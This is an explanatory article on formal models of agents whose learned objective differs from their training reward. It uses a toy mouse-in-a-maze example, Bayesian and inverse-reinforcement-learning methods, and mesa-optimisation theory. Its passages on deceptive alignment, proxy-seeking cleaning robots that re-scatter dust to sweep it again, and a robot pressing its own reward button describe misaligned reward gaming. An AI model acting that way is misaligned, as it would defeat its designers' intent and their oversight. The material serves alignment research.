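# Formal models of agents whose internal objective differs from their training objective

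## Rewards, policies and what a trained agent is after

Reinforcement learning is a machine learning method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. The trained program, which researchers call an agent, does not necessarily pursue the score or the thing that the score measures. Suppose an agent always found cheese at the right-hand end of its maze during training, and it still runs there after someone has moved the cheese. Its trainers scored it on finding cheese, but it behaves as if its goal were to reach the right-hand end.

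Researchers who model such agents formally want to replace that loose description with one that observation could refute. To do so, they must define what it means for an agent's objective to differ from its training score and identify which observations would reveal the difference. This requires a precise account of the task and of the agent's behaviour, and a rule for comparing explanations of that behaviour.

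### The task and the agent

The usual model of the task is the Markov decision process. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe it as an agent and its environment interacting in discrete steps. At each step the agent receives the current state, which describes its situation, and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. The function p(s′, r | s, a) describes the environment completely by giving the probability that action a in state s leads to the new state s′ and the reward r.

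One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It has two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, recharge. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it. Searching on a low battery therefore yields a positive reward if the charge lasts and a negative one if it runs out, and the probabilities p determine how often each happens.

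"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on how one describes the situation. For example, if a door opens only for an agent that picked up a key ten steps ago, the state has to record that the agent holds the key.

The agent's policy, π, is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action a in each state s. For example, a policy might be to turn right with probability 0.9. When there are too many states to list, a neural network can compute the probabilities from a description of the state, such as a picture of the maze. The network produces probabilities for any picture, including pictures unlike any it was trained on.

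Training aims to raise the expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the expected return is the average of G over the randomness in the environment and the policy. An exercise from Sutton and Barto shows why the discount matters. A robot in a maze receives 1 for escaping and 0 at every other step, and it doesn't get better at escaping with training. Without a discount, escaping after five steps and escaping after five thousand both give a return of 1, so the return doesn't favor the quicker escape. With γ = 0.9, escaping on the fifth step gives a return of 0.9⁴, about 0.66, and escaping on the tenth gives 0.9⁹, about 0.39.

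The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

### A mouse with one decision

In an invented example, a simulated mouse starts each level at a fork and turns once, left or right, and the level ends. The training reward is 1 if the mouse reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise. Each level contains a single reward, so discounting has no effect and the value of a turn is the reward it brings. In every training level, the cheese is at the right end. After training, the mouse turns right with probability 0.9 in every level, wherever the cheese is. The example simplifies real experiments from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), in which agents were trained in mazes where the cheese always lay in the upper right corner.

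Two rewards could describe the mouse's goal. The "cheese" reward is 1 if the mouse reaches the cheese, the "right end" reward is 1 if it reaches the right end, and both are 0 otherwise. The mouse's expected return under each is as follows.

| Level | "Cheese" | "Right end" |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese on the right, as in training | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cheese on the left | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The first row is the source of the trouble, and it helps to look at how training uses the reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a standard method, Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value and moves it towards what the agent receives. For the mouse, where nothing follows the turn, the rule reduces to

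new Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q),

where α sets the size of the step. With α = 0.5 and a start at zero, the estimate for turning right goes to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and on towards 1, while the estimate for turning left stays at 0. The agent mostly takes the action with the higher estimate and now and then, with some small probability ε, takes another one, so that it keeps trying alternatives. With ε = 0.1 that yields exactly the mouse's 9 right turns in 10.

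Suppose the programmer replaces "cheese" with "right end" in the code that computes the reward. On the training levels, a right turn still earns 1 and a left turn still earns 0, so every update is the same. If the random numbers are also the same, training produces an identical mouse. The original training reward is "cheese" in the sense that the programmer wrote it that way, and it also covers levels with the cheese on the left, but only its scores on the levels the mouse met in training could affect the mouse. More practice on those levels would not change this. If the finished mouse favours the right end over the cheese, the explanation has to lie in what Langosco and colleagues call the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm, meaning their tendency to pick up some patterns more readily than others.

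A level with the cheese on the left breaks the tie. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets afterwards. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, warn that machine learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs from the distribution of their training data. An agent that stored its values in a table would have no learned entry for the new level. A neural network still produces an output, and that output can be coherent. When the cheese moves, the mouse turns right as dependably as before, which makes it tempting to credit it with a goal.

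A learned objective can also go wrong in a more literal way, as in the post *What is inner alignment?*, which describes a network that must choose among options in a long series of small tasks. Each option returns an observation o, and the training process scores the choice by a fixed function f(o) that the network does not receive as an input while choosing. To do well, the network has to form its own approximation of f. If the observations later come from a different distribution, the approximation may be poor there, and the network will then choose well by its approximation but badly by f. The mouse does not need an internal approximation of its reward, since a habit of turning right would earn it just as much.

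### Intended goal, training reward and a further gap

An older and more familiar problem is that an agent can do the wrong thing because its designers reward the wrong thing. Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it might find a way to capture them even if it loses the game. In that case, the training reward (captures) differs from the intended goal (winning). Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call the task of closing that gap outer alignment.

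The mouse's designers did not make this mistake, since they wanted it to find cheese and rewarded it for doing so. The formal models discussed here concern a further gap, between the training reward and the agent's own objective. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment" for cases where the agent itself runs a search guided by an objective.

The textbook account leaves little room for a gap between an agent's objective and its reward. Sutton and Barto write that "the agent always learns to maximize its reward", so the designer's task is to choose the reward with care. They also treat the computation of the reward as part of the environment, outside the agent, because it defines the task. Under that convention, the agent's goal is fixed before training begins, and the trained program might contain nothing that corresponds to it. Langosco and colleagues argue instead that optimising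 a model for a reward R does not guarantee that the model learns to pursue R rather than a proxy, meaning another reward that correlates with R in training. The two views hardly differ on the training levels, since a mouse that turns right is close to maximising the "cheese" reward there. They differ on levels that training never included, where the textbook's claim is not guaranteed to hold.

### Weighing one reward against another

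How strongly should the mouse's turns persuade an observer that it is after the right end? Bayes' rule supplies the arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives a form for comparing two rival hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, in the light of evidence E:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

After new evidence, the odds of one hypothesis against another equal the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, considers a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20 tosses. The chance of that result is about 0.243 if heads has a probability of 0.85 and about 0.0011 if the coin is fair, so the likelihood ratio is about 223. An observer who considered only these two possibilities and began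 with odds of 100 to 1 that the coin was fair should end with odds of a little over 2 to 1 that it is not.

For the mouse, let H₁ be that it acts on "right end" and H₂ that it acts on "cheese". To work out the probability of a turn under either hypothesis, the observer needs a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how an agent with a given reward acts. Suppose that a mouse makes the turn its reward favours 9 times in 10. In a training level, a right turn has a probability of 0.9 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and even a thousand such levels leave the odds unchanged. In a level with the cheese on the left, a right turn has a probability of 0.9 under H₁ and 0.1 under H₂, so it multiplies the odds in favour of H₁ by 9, and a left turn divides them by 9. After ten of these levels, with nine right turns and one left, even odds become 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to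 1, in favour of H₁.

That number depends heavily on the behaviour model. Rawat and Rust note that a perfect maximiser of a reward will in general take one best action every time. If the observer had assumed perfect maximisers, the single left turn would have been impossible under "right end" and each of the nine right turns impossible under "cheese". The observer would have had to reject both hypotheses, and the ratio would have been 0 divided by 0. The model has to allow for some error before behaviour can favour either reward, and the size of that allowance affects the ratio.

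The odds of 43 million to 1 also compare only two rewards. A reward for getting away from the left end predicts the same turns as a reward for reaching the right end, so these ten levels give the observer no evidence for choosing between them. Langosco and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity with an agent that ran to the end of its level in the video game CoinRun, and they did further experiments to distinguish "move right" from "move to the wall". The odds don't show what inside the mouse produces its turns, either. The reward that best explains an agent's behaviour is its behavioural objective. It may correspond to something in the network that guides the agent's choices, called an internal objective, or it may summarise a habit.

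### Where the question came from

People often introduce the idea with an analogy from biology. To a first approximation, evolution selected human ancestors for passing on their genes. Yet humans care a lot about food and love and hardly at all about the frequency of their genes, and some choose not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues use this analogy but do not expect it to survive close scrutiny, offering it as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". That seems about right, since it makes the gap believable but gives no way to measure it. Langosco and colleagues trace the observation to 2010 work by Singh and colleagues, which also found that an agent with limited experience or computing power will often earn more of the true reward if its designers train it on a proxy, so a proxy is not always a defect, at least while conditions stay the same.

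Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how to infer a reward from observed behaviour, which they assumed to be optimal. This reverses the usual problem of finding good behaviour for a given reward. The intended uses were teaching machines by demonstration and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. They saw that many different rewards fit any given policy, and they proposed rules of thumb for choosing among them. Economists had already been using similar mathematics to infer preferences from sequences of choices, as Rawat and Rust recount. The methods now work at scale. One project used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers value in a route.

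In those applications the reward is unknown because it belongs to people. The designers of a trained agent know the training reward exactly, because they wrote or built it, but they apply inverse reinforcement learning anyway to check whether it recovers the same reward. In 2018 Leike and colleagues named the discrepancy the "reward-result gap". Their agents train on a reward model, which is a reward function learned from a user's feedback, and the gap is the difference between that model and the reward that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's policy. The mouse was trained on a reward for reaching the cheese, but the recovered reward would be something like reaching the right end, if the levels with the cheese on the left count as evidence. The definition also covers an agent that has merely learned its task badly, since the causes that Leike and colleagues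 list include rewards that come too rarely, training that stalls and agents that explore too little.

A year later, in 2019, Hubinger and colleagues picked out one cause. The trained system may itself be an optimiser, searching possible outputs or plans for those that score well by a standard represented inside it. Training only has to find a standard that works on the training data. Their toy example is a maze in which every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score until someone paints the doors blue. This was a thought experiment, but by 2021 Langosco and colleagues had trained agents that behaved in much the same way.

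## Training, internal and behavioural objectives

Later writers mostly use or argue with the definitions that Hubinger and colleagues set out in 2019. These definitions rest on the word "optimiser", which the paper reserves for a system that searches for outputs, plans or policies using an objective function that it represents explicitly. Whether a system qualifies depends on what happens inside it, so good results alone are not enough. A bottle cap holds water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimiser because it runs no search. The optimiser was the person who searched through possible designs and chose one that worked.

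### Three definitions

Training is an optimiser in this sense because it searches through settings of a network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how the network behaves. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimiser, and they call the criterion it uses to choose among systems the base objective. In reinforcement learning, the base objective is usually the expected return, computed from the training reward.

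Sometimes training will find a network that is itself an optimiser, called a mesa-optimiser. Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that "mesa" is a Greek prefix meant as the opposite of "meta". A mesa-optimiser's mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to choose among its possible outputs. The term "mesa-optimiser" implies only that the network's computation includes a search, not that the network contains a second agent.

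The behavioural objective is the reward that best explains what a system does. Formally, it is the reward that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective. For example, a reward of 1 for whatever a brick does and 0 for anything else fits the brick's behaviour perfectly, but it adds no information to a description of that behaviour.

If the mesa-optimiser always finds the best policy by its own standard, two lines summarise how the base objective and the mesa-objective are connected:

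θ\* = arg max over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where

π_θ = arg max over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, E for an average over situations, and "arg max" for the choice that maximizes the expression after it. In the first line, training picks the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective. In the second, a network with parameters θ follows the policy that is best by its own objective, O_mesa. O_mesa does not appear in the first line, so training cannot distinguish two internal objectives that lead to the same policy.

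Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, where nothing else can turn the lamp on. The reward depends on the lamp. A system that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight will both press as often as they can. Although the timing of the reward shows that it comes from the lamp, a process that selects systems by their output alone gives both the same score.

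### Four mice that behave alike

For the mouse at its fork, the base objective is the average "cheese" reward over the training levels, and the trained mouse scores 0.9 on it. The behavioural objective is "right end", provided that the evidence includes levels with the cheese on the left and the behaviour model allows for one wrong turn in ten. The description so far doesn't determine whether the mouse has a mesa-objective, because at least four different mechanisms would produce the same turns if each had a random fault that reversed its choice one time in ten.

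| Inside the mouse | Internal objective | Behavioural objective |
|---|---|---|
| A stored instruction to turn right | None | "Right end" |
| A search for the turn that leads to the right end | "Right end" | "Right end" |
| A search for the turn that leads to cheese, with a fixed belief that cheese is on the right | "Cheese" | "Right end" |
| A search for the turn that avoids cheese, with a fixed belief that cheese is on the left | "No cheese" | "Right end" |

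The mouse with the stored instruction is a lookup table with a single entry. A tabular model, which learns the correct output for each input separately, still has a behavioural objective, but Hubinger and colleagues note that it can never be a mesa-optimiser.

The mouse that wrongly believes cheese is always on the right has an internal objective that exactly matches the training reward, but it is an incompetent searcher. When the cheese is on the left, the mouse reaches it one time in ten, which is worse by its own standard than tossing a coin. An observer who watched the ten levels described earlier, in which the mouse turned right nine times and left once, would reject "cheese" in favour of "right end" at odds of 43 million to 1. An observer who knew about the false belief could reach the opposite conclusion.

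The definition does not settle some borderline cases. A mouse trained by Q-learning chooses by comparing its two stored values, which might count either as a very small search with an explicit criterion or as reading off an answer already computed during training. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a general and precise definition of "optimiser", and that a system might need more than search, or something other than search, to have a coherent objective.

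### Pseudo-alignment

A mesa-optimiser is robustly aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective across different distributions of situations. It is pseudo-aligned if the two objectives agree on past training data but not robustly beyond it. Hubinger and colleagues describe three ways this can happen, mostly using a cleaning robot as the example.

In proxy alignment, the robot pursues a proxy that correlates with a clean floor in training. It might count how often it has swept a dusty floor. Sweeping cleans the floor as a side effect, so the robot scores well until it can scatter the dust and sweep it up again. Alternatively, it might maximise the dust in its vacuum cleaner. It then cleans the floor as a means of collecting dust, and will abandon the floor when it discovers the soil in a potted plant. Neither case describes the mouse that searches for the right-hand end, since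 reaching that end does not cause the cheese to be there. Instead, a right turn in its training levels is a common cause of reaching both the end and the cheese, which Hubinger and colleagues' general account of proxy alignment also covers.

Approximate alignment arises when the network cannot represent the base objective exactly. In one of the small tasks described earlier, a network must form its own estimate of a fixed scoring function f. That network would be an example if it searched for options that score highly under its estimate. Its objective would be close to the base objective, and the error would matter most on observations unlike those in training.

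In suboptimality alignment, a misaligned system behaves well because of a mistake. Suppose the robot's objective is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence, and it believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It will clean diligently until it learns otherwise. Similarly, the cheese-avoiding mouse's false belief sends it to the cheese in every training level except when the random fault occurs. Better eyesight would ruin its score. The mouse that seeks cheese and believes it is always on the right behaves identically, but better eyesight would help it because only its belief is wrong.

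Hubinger and colleagues describe another form of pseudo-alignment, called deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues the base objective only as a means to its own objective.

### Objectives of different types

These definitions depend on whether the mesa-objective "agrees" with the base objective, but it is not obvious that the two can agree, because they take different inputs. The base objective scores a whole system or its policy, while the mesa-objective scores a candidate output or a predicted outcome, in whatever form the network represents it. Until someone specifies how to translate one kind of input into the other, the two objectives neither agree nor disagree, and there is no "gap" between them for better training to narrow.

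For simple tasks, it is easy to translate between the training objective and the internal one. Training usually averages scores from single episodes, and for the mouse each score depends on the level and the end reached. The mouse that searches for the right-hand end scores the end it predicts it will reach. If predicted ends correspond to real ones, the training score and the internal score apply to the same four combinations of cheese position and end reached. They agree on the two combinations with the cheese on the right and are opposite on the other two.

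The mouse with the false belief about cheese is harder to translate. Its search favours whichever turn carries its internal label for cheese. If the label means cheese, its objective matches the training reward. If the label means whatever triggers it, which is always the right end, its objective is "right end". Both translations fit all its turns so far, but they imply different behaviour if its vision were corrected. The objection is therefore correct that the gap between the two objectives has no size until someone chooses a translation, but they can still be compared after that.

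*Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) offers another test, under which an agent is inner aligned if the best policy for its mesa-objective is "impact aligned" with the base objective. The base objective can score a policy. The best policy for "right end" earns the full "cheese" reward of 1 in training and 0 when the cheese is on the left, while the best policy for "cheese" earns 1 in both cases. The shortfall is therefore 0 in training and 1 on the new levels. This shortfall is a usable measure, but the post does not fully support it, because it defines impact alignment only in relation to humans, as not taking actions that people would judge bad or dangerous. Working out the best policy for an internal objective also requires knowing which real outcomes satisfy that objective, so the translation problem remains.

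The two functions are easiest to compare when they already apply to the same thing. Hubinger and colleagues cite Ibarz and colleagues, who scored the same recorded episodes with a true and a learned reward and plotted one score against the other. If one score rises steadily with the other, that suggests the two rewards are aligned.

### Reward as reinforcement

Even with a translation, the reward may be the wrong thing to compare an internal objective with. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He also argues that a reward is better understood as a means of changing the network, by strengthening some of its computations, than as a statement of how good outcomes are.

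The mechanism is plain in REINFORCE, one of the algorithms that the essay covers. Suppose a single adjustable number w sets the mouse's probability of turning right, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)). After a right turn, the algorithm makes the change

new w = old w + α × reward × (1 − p),

where α again sets the size of the step. With α = 1 and a start at w = 0, where the mouse turns right half the time, one rewarded right turn raises p to about 0.62 and a second raises it to about 0.71. An unrewarded left turn changes nothing. The reward appears only as a multiplier on the change, and the update contains no information about what the programmer gave the reward for.

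Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations about trash that led the robot to put it in the can. Later the robot may work out that if it pressed the button, it would become more inclined to press it again. Turner argues that the robot has no reason to do so, since nothing in its history has strengthened a concern for the button.

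Training that selects agents for high reward does not necessarily produce agents that seek reward, because it selects just as strongly for agents that seek anything that always accompanies the reward, like the red of the doors in the earlier maze. Some theorems do guarantee convergence to a reward-maximising policy. Turner's example is value iteration, which keeps a table of every state and passes the value of a distant reward back through all the states that lead to it. Agents in the real world do not explore everything in this way, since one that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

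Turner states some of the argument's limits. A note added in 2023 restricts it to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the agent does not plan with a model of its environment. A program built to search for actions with high predicted reward does have reward as its target. Turner also had not analysed agents that start as pretrained language models. Such a model has been trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already contain a computation about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. This is a large exception, since many of today's most capable agents start as language models.

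Training still selects according to the base objective, and Turner finds it useful to think about selection when looking for possible failures. But his essay undermines the expectation that a well-trained agent will have the reward as its internal objective unless something goes wrong. Under the methods it covers, an agent ordinarily acquires a different objective, and what matters is which one it acquires.

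### Failures without an inner optimiser

A mouse that has only a stored instruction will also run away from the cheese when the cheese is on the left. Stating the concern that an agent will behave badly in new situations therefore does not seem to require an inner optimiser. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (2021) contrasts Hubinger's "objective-focused approach" with the "generalization-focused approach" of the researcher Rohin Shah. In Shah's approach, the two problems are to get the desired behaviour in training and to make sure that behaviour stays acceptable elsewhere. On this view, an account of the system's goals is useful insofar as it helps to predict behaviour outside training.

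In Hubinger's terminology post, an agent is "objective robust" if the best policy for its behavioural objective is aligned with the base objective, and "capability robust" if it performs well on its behavioural objective even away from the training distribution. Inner alignment is then a special case of objective robustness for agents that are mesa-optimisers. According to the post, a mesa-optimiser's behavioural objective should match its mesa-objective, so aligning the mesa-objective also aligns the behavioural objective. The mouse that seeks cheese on the wrong side is a counterexample if the observer infers its behavioural objective directly from its turns, since its internal objective is cheese but its behavioural objective is the right-hand end.

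The difficulty is the phrase "perfect inverse reinforcement learning". If the method assumes that agents make no errors, it will always find a reward on which the agent did as well as possible, so no agent can lack capability robustness. If the method allows for errors, it needs a rule for distinguishing them from unusual preferences. A critical review published with the post considers an AI researcher who builds a dangerous system without realising it, and finds no clear sense in which that researcher fails to be capability robust.

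Measuring generalisation directly avoids these puzzles. The mouse finds the cheese 9 times in 10 in training and once in 10 when the cheese is on the left, however it works internally. But we can't predict from those two rates how it will behave in a third kind of level. Suppose a wall blocks the direct path to the right end, but there is a detour. A mouse that searches for that end will usually take the detour, while a mouse with a stored instruction to go right will run into the wall. It seems best to treat an internal objective as one hypothesis to explain the change in behaviour, and to keep it only if it helps predict such cases. The hypothesis can be useful even if the agent does not search explicitly. Demski, in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, likewise argues that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimiser does not require explicit search.

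Economists have since used a similar term for a property that involves no inner goal. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) call a system internally aligned if training it on a given loss function (a penalty for errors) produces a model that does best by that same function. They trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. For one version, they used a loss that weighted pneumonia 99 to 1 against other classes, to reflect the greater danger of missing it. For another, they used an unweighted loss and adjusted the predictions afterwards. The unweighted version did better on the weighted loss in all five runs and at every stage of training. They attribute this to the weights inflating every prediction of pneumonia, which leaves less to gain from learning to tell the X-rays apart.

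By this definition, the mouse is internally misaligned even on its training levels, because it finds the cheese only 9 times in 10, while a mouse that always turned right would find it every time. Hubinger and colleagues would not count those missed turns as evidence of a different goal. Because the two definitions measure different things, a result about one is only weak evidence about the other.

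### What a formal theory would need

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Demski argues that researchers spend too much effort disputing illustrations, such as the analogy with evolution, and too little on the lack of a safety proof. The reason for concern is that a rich space of possible programs contains some mesa-optimisers with harmful objectives, and some of these will score very well on the training objective. A powerful search keeps only the few programs that score very well, so it may return a harmful one. Refuting a particular story about how a harmful objective develops does not refute this argument. A safety proof would have to show that the outcome is impossible or very improbable, and Demski knew of hardly any setting where that could be done.

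Such a proof needs a definition of what it rules out, and Demski considers "internal search" too vague. Demski calls a definition "tight" if it covers at least everything dangerous, so that excluding whatever meets the definition excludes the danger. Generalisation accuracy is tight, because a strong enough guarantee of correct behaviour in new situations would rule out every such failure. However, ordinary guarantees concern how often errors occur, and a single error at a critical moment could be catastrophic, so Demski suggests weighting errors by their importance. Two other definitions concern the system's internal workings, and would exclude systems that perform substantial inference after training or systems that represent goals explicitly. Demski is unsure whether either is tight. Neither clearly is for the mouse's failure, since both definitions allow the stored instruction that leads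 it away from the cheese.

Demski doubts that favouring simple programs would exclude mesa-optimisers. A mesa-optimiser has to contain a goal and a planning method as well as what it knows about the world, which could make it a longer program. But a program that predicts human behaviour must already describe goals and planning, so having a goal of its own may add very little to its length.

Favouring small, fast programs does not clearly help either. A limit on size favours cleverer algorithms over lookup tables, which have no goals and might seem the quickest way to do a task. A table for 30 yes-or-no inputs needs more than a billion entries. A combined measure adds the program's length in bits to the logarithm of its running time, so that doubling the time adds as much to the measure as one extra bit. A designer can give running time more weight, but a system that runs for years could do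 a harmful computation a little at a time and stay within any limit this sets.

Demski also considers a method that does not require identifying the harmful programs. It runs, say, a hundred candidate programs together, gives an answer only when they all agree, and requests more feedback when they don't. If at least one candidate is harmless and always accurate, no harmful candidate can control the answer, though any harmful candidate can prevent an answer by disagreeing.

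## Models that turn a reward into action probabilities

A reward alone does not predict behaviour. Suppose a mouse's reward is 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for everything else. This is consistent with the mouse turning either left or right, since it could be clumsy, mistaken or perverse. To predict the turn, an observer also needs a behaviour model, which converts the reward into action probabilities. An agent's behavioural objective depends on which behaviour model the observer chooses.

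Nobody has the true model of how people's preferences lead to their behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete model would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Most methods for inferring rewards instead assume that the agent is perfectly optimal, or that it follows one of two simple models of noisy choice, the Boltzmann policy or maximum causal entropy.

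### Perfect choice and random errors

A perfectly optimal agent only ever takes an action with the highest value. The optimal action value Q\* satisfies the Bellman equation

Q\*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′)],

where E stands for the average over the possible next states s′. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards.

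*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* relied on this model, in which the agent always chooses the option it values most. Such an agent takes both turns at the same fork only if it values them equally. An observer who saw the mouse turn right nine times and left once would have to conclude, implausibly, that it has no preference between the two.

An obvious fix is to let the agent take a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise pick one of the others at random. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) reports that Orseau and colleagues used a model of this kind in 2018 to estimate whether a system is an agent with goals or "just a device". With ε = 0.1 the model fits the mouse, but it makes all errors equally likely. Suppose another fork has three exits, leading to a whole piece of cheese (worth 1), half a piece (worth 0.5) and nothing (worth 0).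 A cheese-seeking mouse that errs at random takes the half piece and the empty exit with probability 0.05 each, although it loses twice as much reward by taking the empty exit.

### The Boltzmann policy

Under the Boltzmann policy, costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the policy approaches perfect choice. If β is negative, the agent favours actions of low value.

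At the mouse's usual fork, the favoured turn is worth 1 and the other 0. With β = ln 9, about 2.2, their weights are exp(ln 9) = 9 and exp(0) = 1, so the mouse takes the favoured turn with probability 9/10. At the fork with three exits, the weights are 9, 3 and 1, so the mouse takes the whole piece about 69% of the time, the half piece 23% and the empty exit 8%.

A value of β means little without the scale of the reward. MacDermott and colleagues consider a mouse that heads for the cheese with probability 0.8. They score success as +1 and failure as −1, which gives β = ln 2, but with scores of 1 and 0 the same mouse would have β = ln 4. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the policy unchanged, so we cannot infer the size of an agent's rewards from its behaviour alone.

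The exponential form looks arbitrary, but it follows from the principle of maximum entropy. This principle recommends the most random distribution that fits what one knows, so as to add no unnecessary assumptions. Take a single decision between options worth r₁, r₂ and so on, and suppose the observer knows only that the agent's average reward is u. The observer then looks for the probabilities pₐ that maximise the entropy

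H = −Σ pₐ ln pₐ, subject to Σ pₐ = 1 and Σ pₐ rₐ = u.

Give the two constraints the Lagrange multipliers λ and β. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each pₐ is zero:

−ln pₐ − 1 + λ + β rₐ = 0, so pₐ = exp(λ − 1) × exp(β rₐ).

The factor exp(λ − 1) is the same for every option and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the Boltzmann formula, with β set so that the average reward equals u.

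With only two options, an average reward of 0.9 already determines the mouse's probabilities, so the principle adds nothing. At the fork with three exits, different probabilities can give the same average, and the principle selects among them. The Boltzmann mouse earns about 0.81 on average there. A mouse could earn the same by never taking the half piece (81% whole, 19% empty), which has an entropy of 0.49, or by never taking the empty exit (62% whole, 38% half), which has an entropy of 0.67. The Boltzmann probabilities have an entropy of 0.79, the highest possible for this average.

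This derivation supports the formula as an observer's cautious guess, not as an account of how any agent works. Economists derived the same formula from a mechanism. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, people always choose the best option, but each option's value includes a part that the observer cannot see. If that hidden part varies independently between options according to a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, with scale σ, the choices follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/σ. For example, a draught at one end of the maze might put the mouse off on some days, so that its occasional left turn is the best choice available rather than a mistake.

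### Maximum causal entropy

When a task has several steps, the Boltzmann policy has an odd feature. Q\* is the value of an action if the agent acts perfectly ever after, yet the same model has the agent making mistakes at every step. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the entropy principle to imitating sequences of choices. In the causal version, which Ziebart set out in 2010, the agent maximises the average of

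Σ γᵗ [Rₜ + α H(π(· | sₜ))].

At each step it receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus, of weight α, for the entropy of its own choice. With β = 1/α, the solution satisfies the soft Bellman equations:

Q_soft(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ V_soft(s′)]

V_soft(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(β Q_soft(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(β [Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)])

The soft Bellman equation differs from the ordinary one only in replacing the maximum with a "soft" maximum, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. As β grows, the soft maximum approaches the ordinary one. For a single decision, the policy is the Boltzmann policy.

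The Boltzmann model using Q\* and the soft equations give different probabilities in a maze with two steps. The mouse first chooses between two rooms, each with two exits. Both exits lead to cheese in the safe room, but only one does in the risky room. Cheese is worth 1, β is ln 9 and there is no discount. A mouse that chooses perfectly can get the cheese from either room, so Q\* is 1 for both and the Boltzmann mouse enters each room half the time. In the soft equations, a room's weight is the sum of its exits' weights, which is 9 + 9 = 18 for the safe room and 9 + 1 = 10 for the risky one. A mouse following these equations therefore enters the safe room with probability 18/28, or about 0.64.

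Skalse and Abate consider this a plausible account of limited rationality, because an agent that makes mistakes has reason to avoid plans that a mistake would ruin. Their example is a traveller who takes a direct train, though a route with several changes would be slightly faster if every connection worked.

The entropy bonus also rewards having options even when they are poor ones, which is less sensible. Suppose the two exits of the safe room each lead to a piece worth 0.9, and the alternative is a plain corridor to a piece worth 1. The weights are about 14.4 for the room and 9 for the corridor, so the mouse usually chooses the room, even though both its pieces are worth less. Rawat and Rust likewise doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policies. The economists' reading avoids this objection because an extra option is useful there, since it might turn out to have a high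 hidden value on the day.

### From turns back to rewards

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), run a behaviour model backwards. They combine a prior probability for each reward with the evidence of an expert's actions, and the result is a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single answer:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × Π π_R(aᵢ | sᵢ).

Here π_R is the policy that the behaviour model predicts for reward R, and the product runs over the observed actions.

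For the mouse, the Boltzmann policy with β = ln 9 gives the same likelihood ratios as the earlier comparison. That comparison began with even odds, but an observer who knows that the programmer rewarded cheese might reasonably start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of "cheese".

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio, "right end" to "cheese" | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of training levels | 1 | 1,000 to 1 for "cheese" |
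| One right turn with the cheese on the left | 9 | 111 to 1 for "cheese" |
| Nine right turns and one left with the cheese on the left | 9⁸ = 43,046,721 | About 43,000 to 1 for "right end" |

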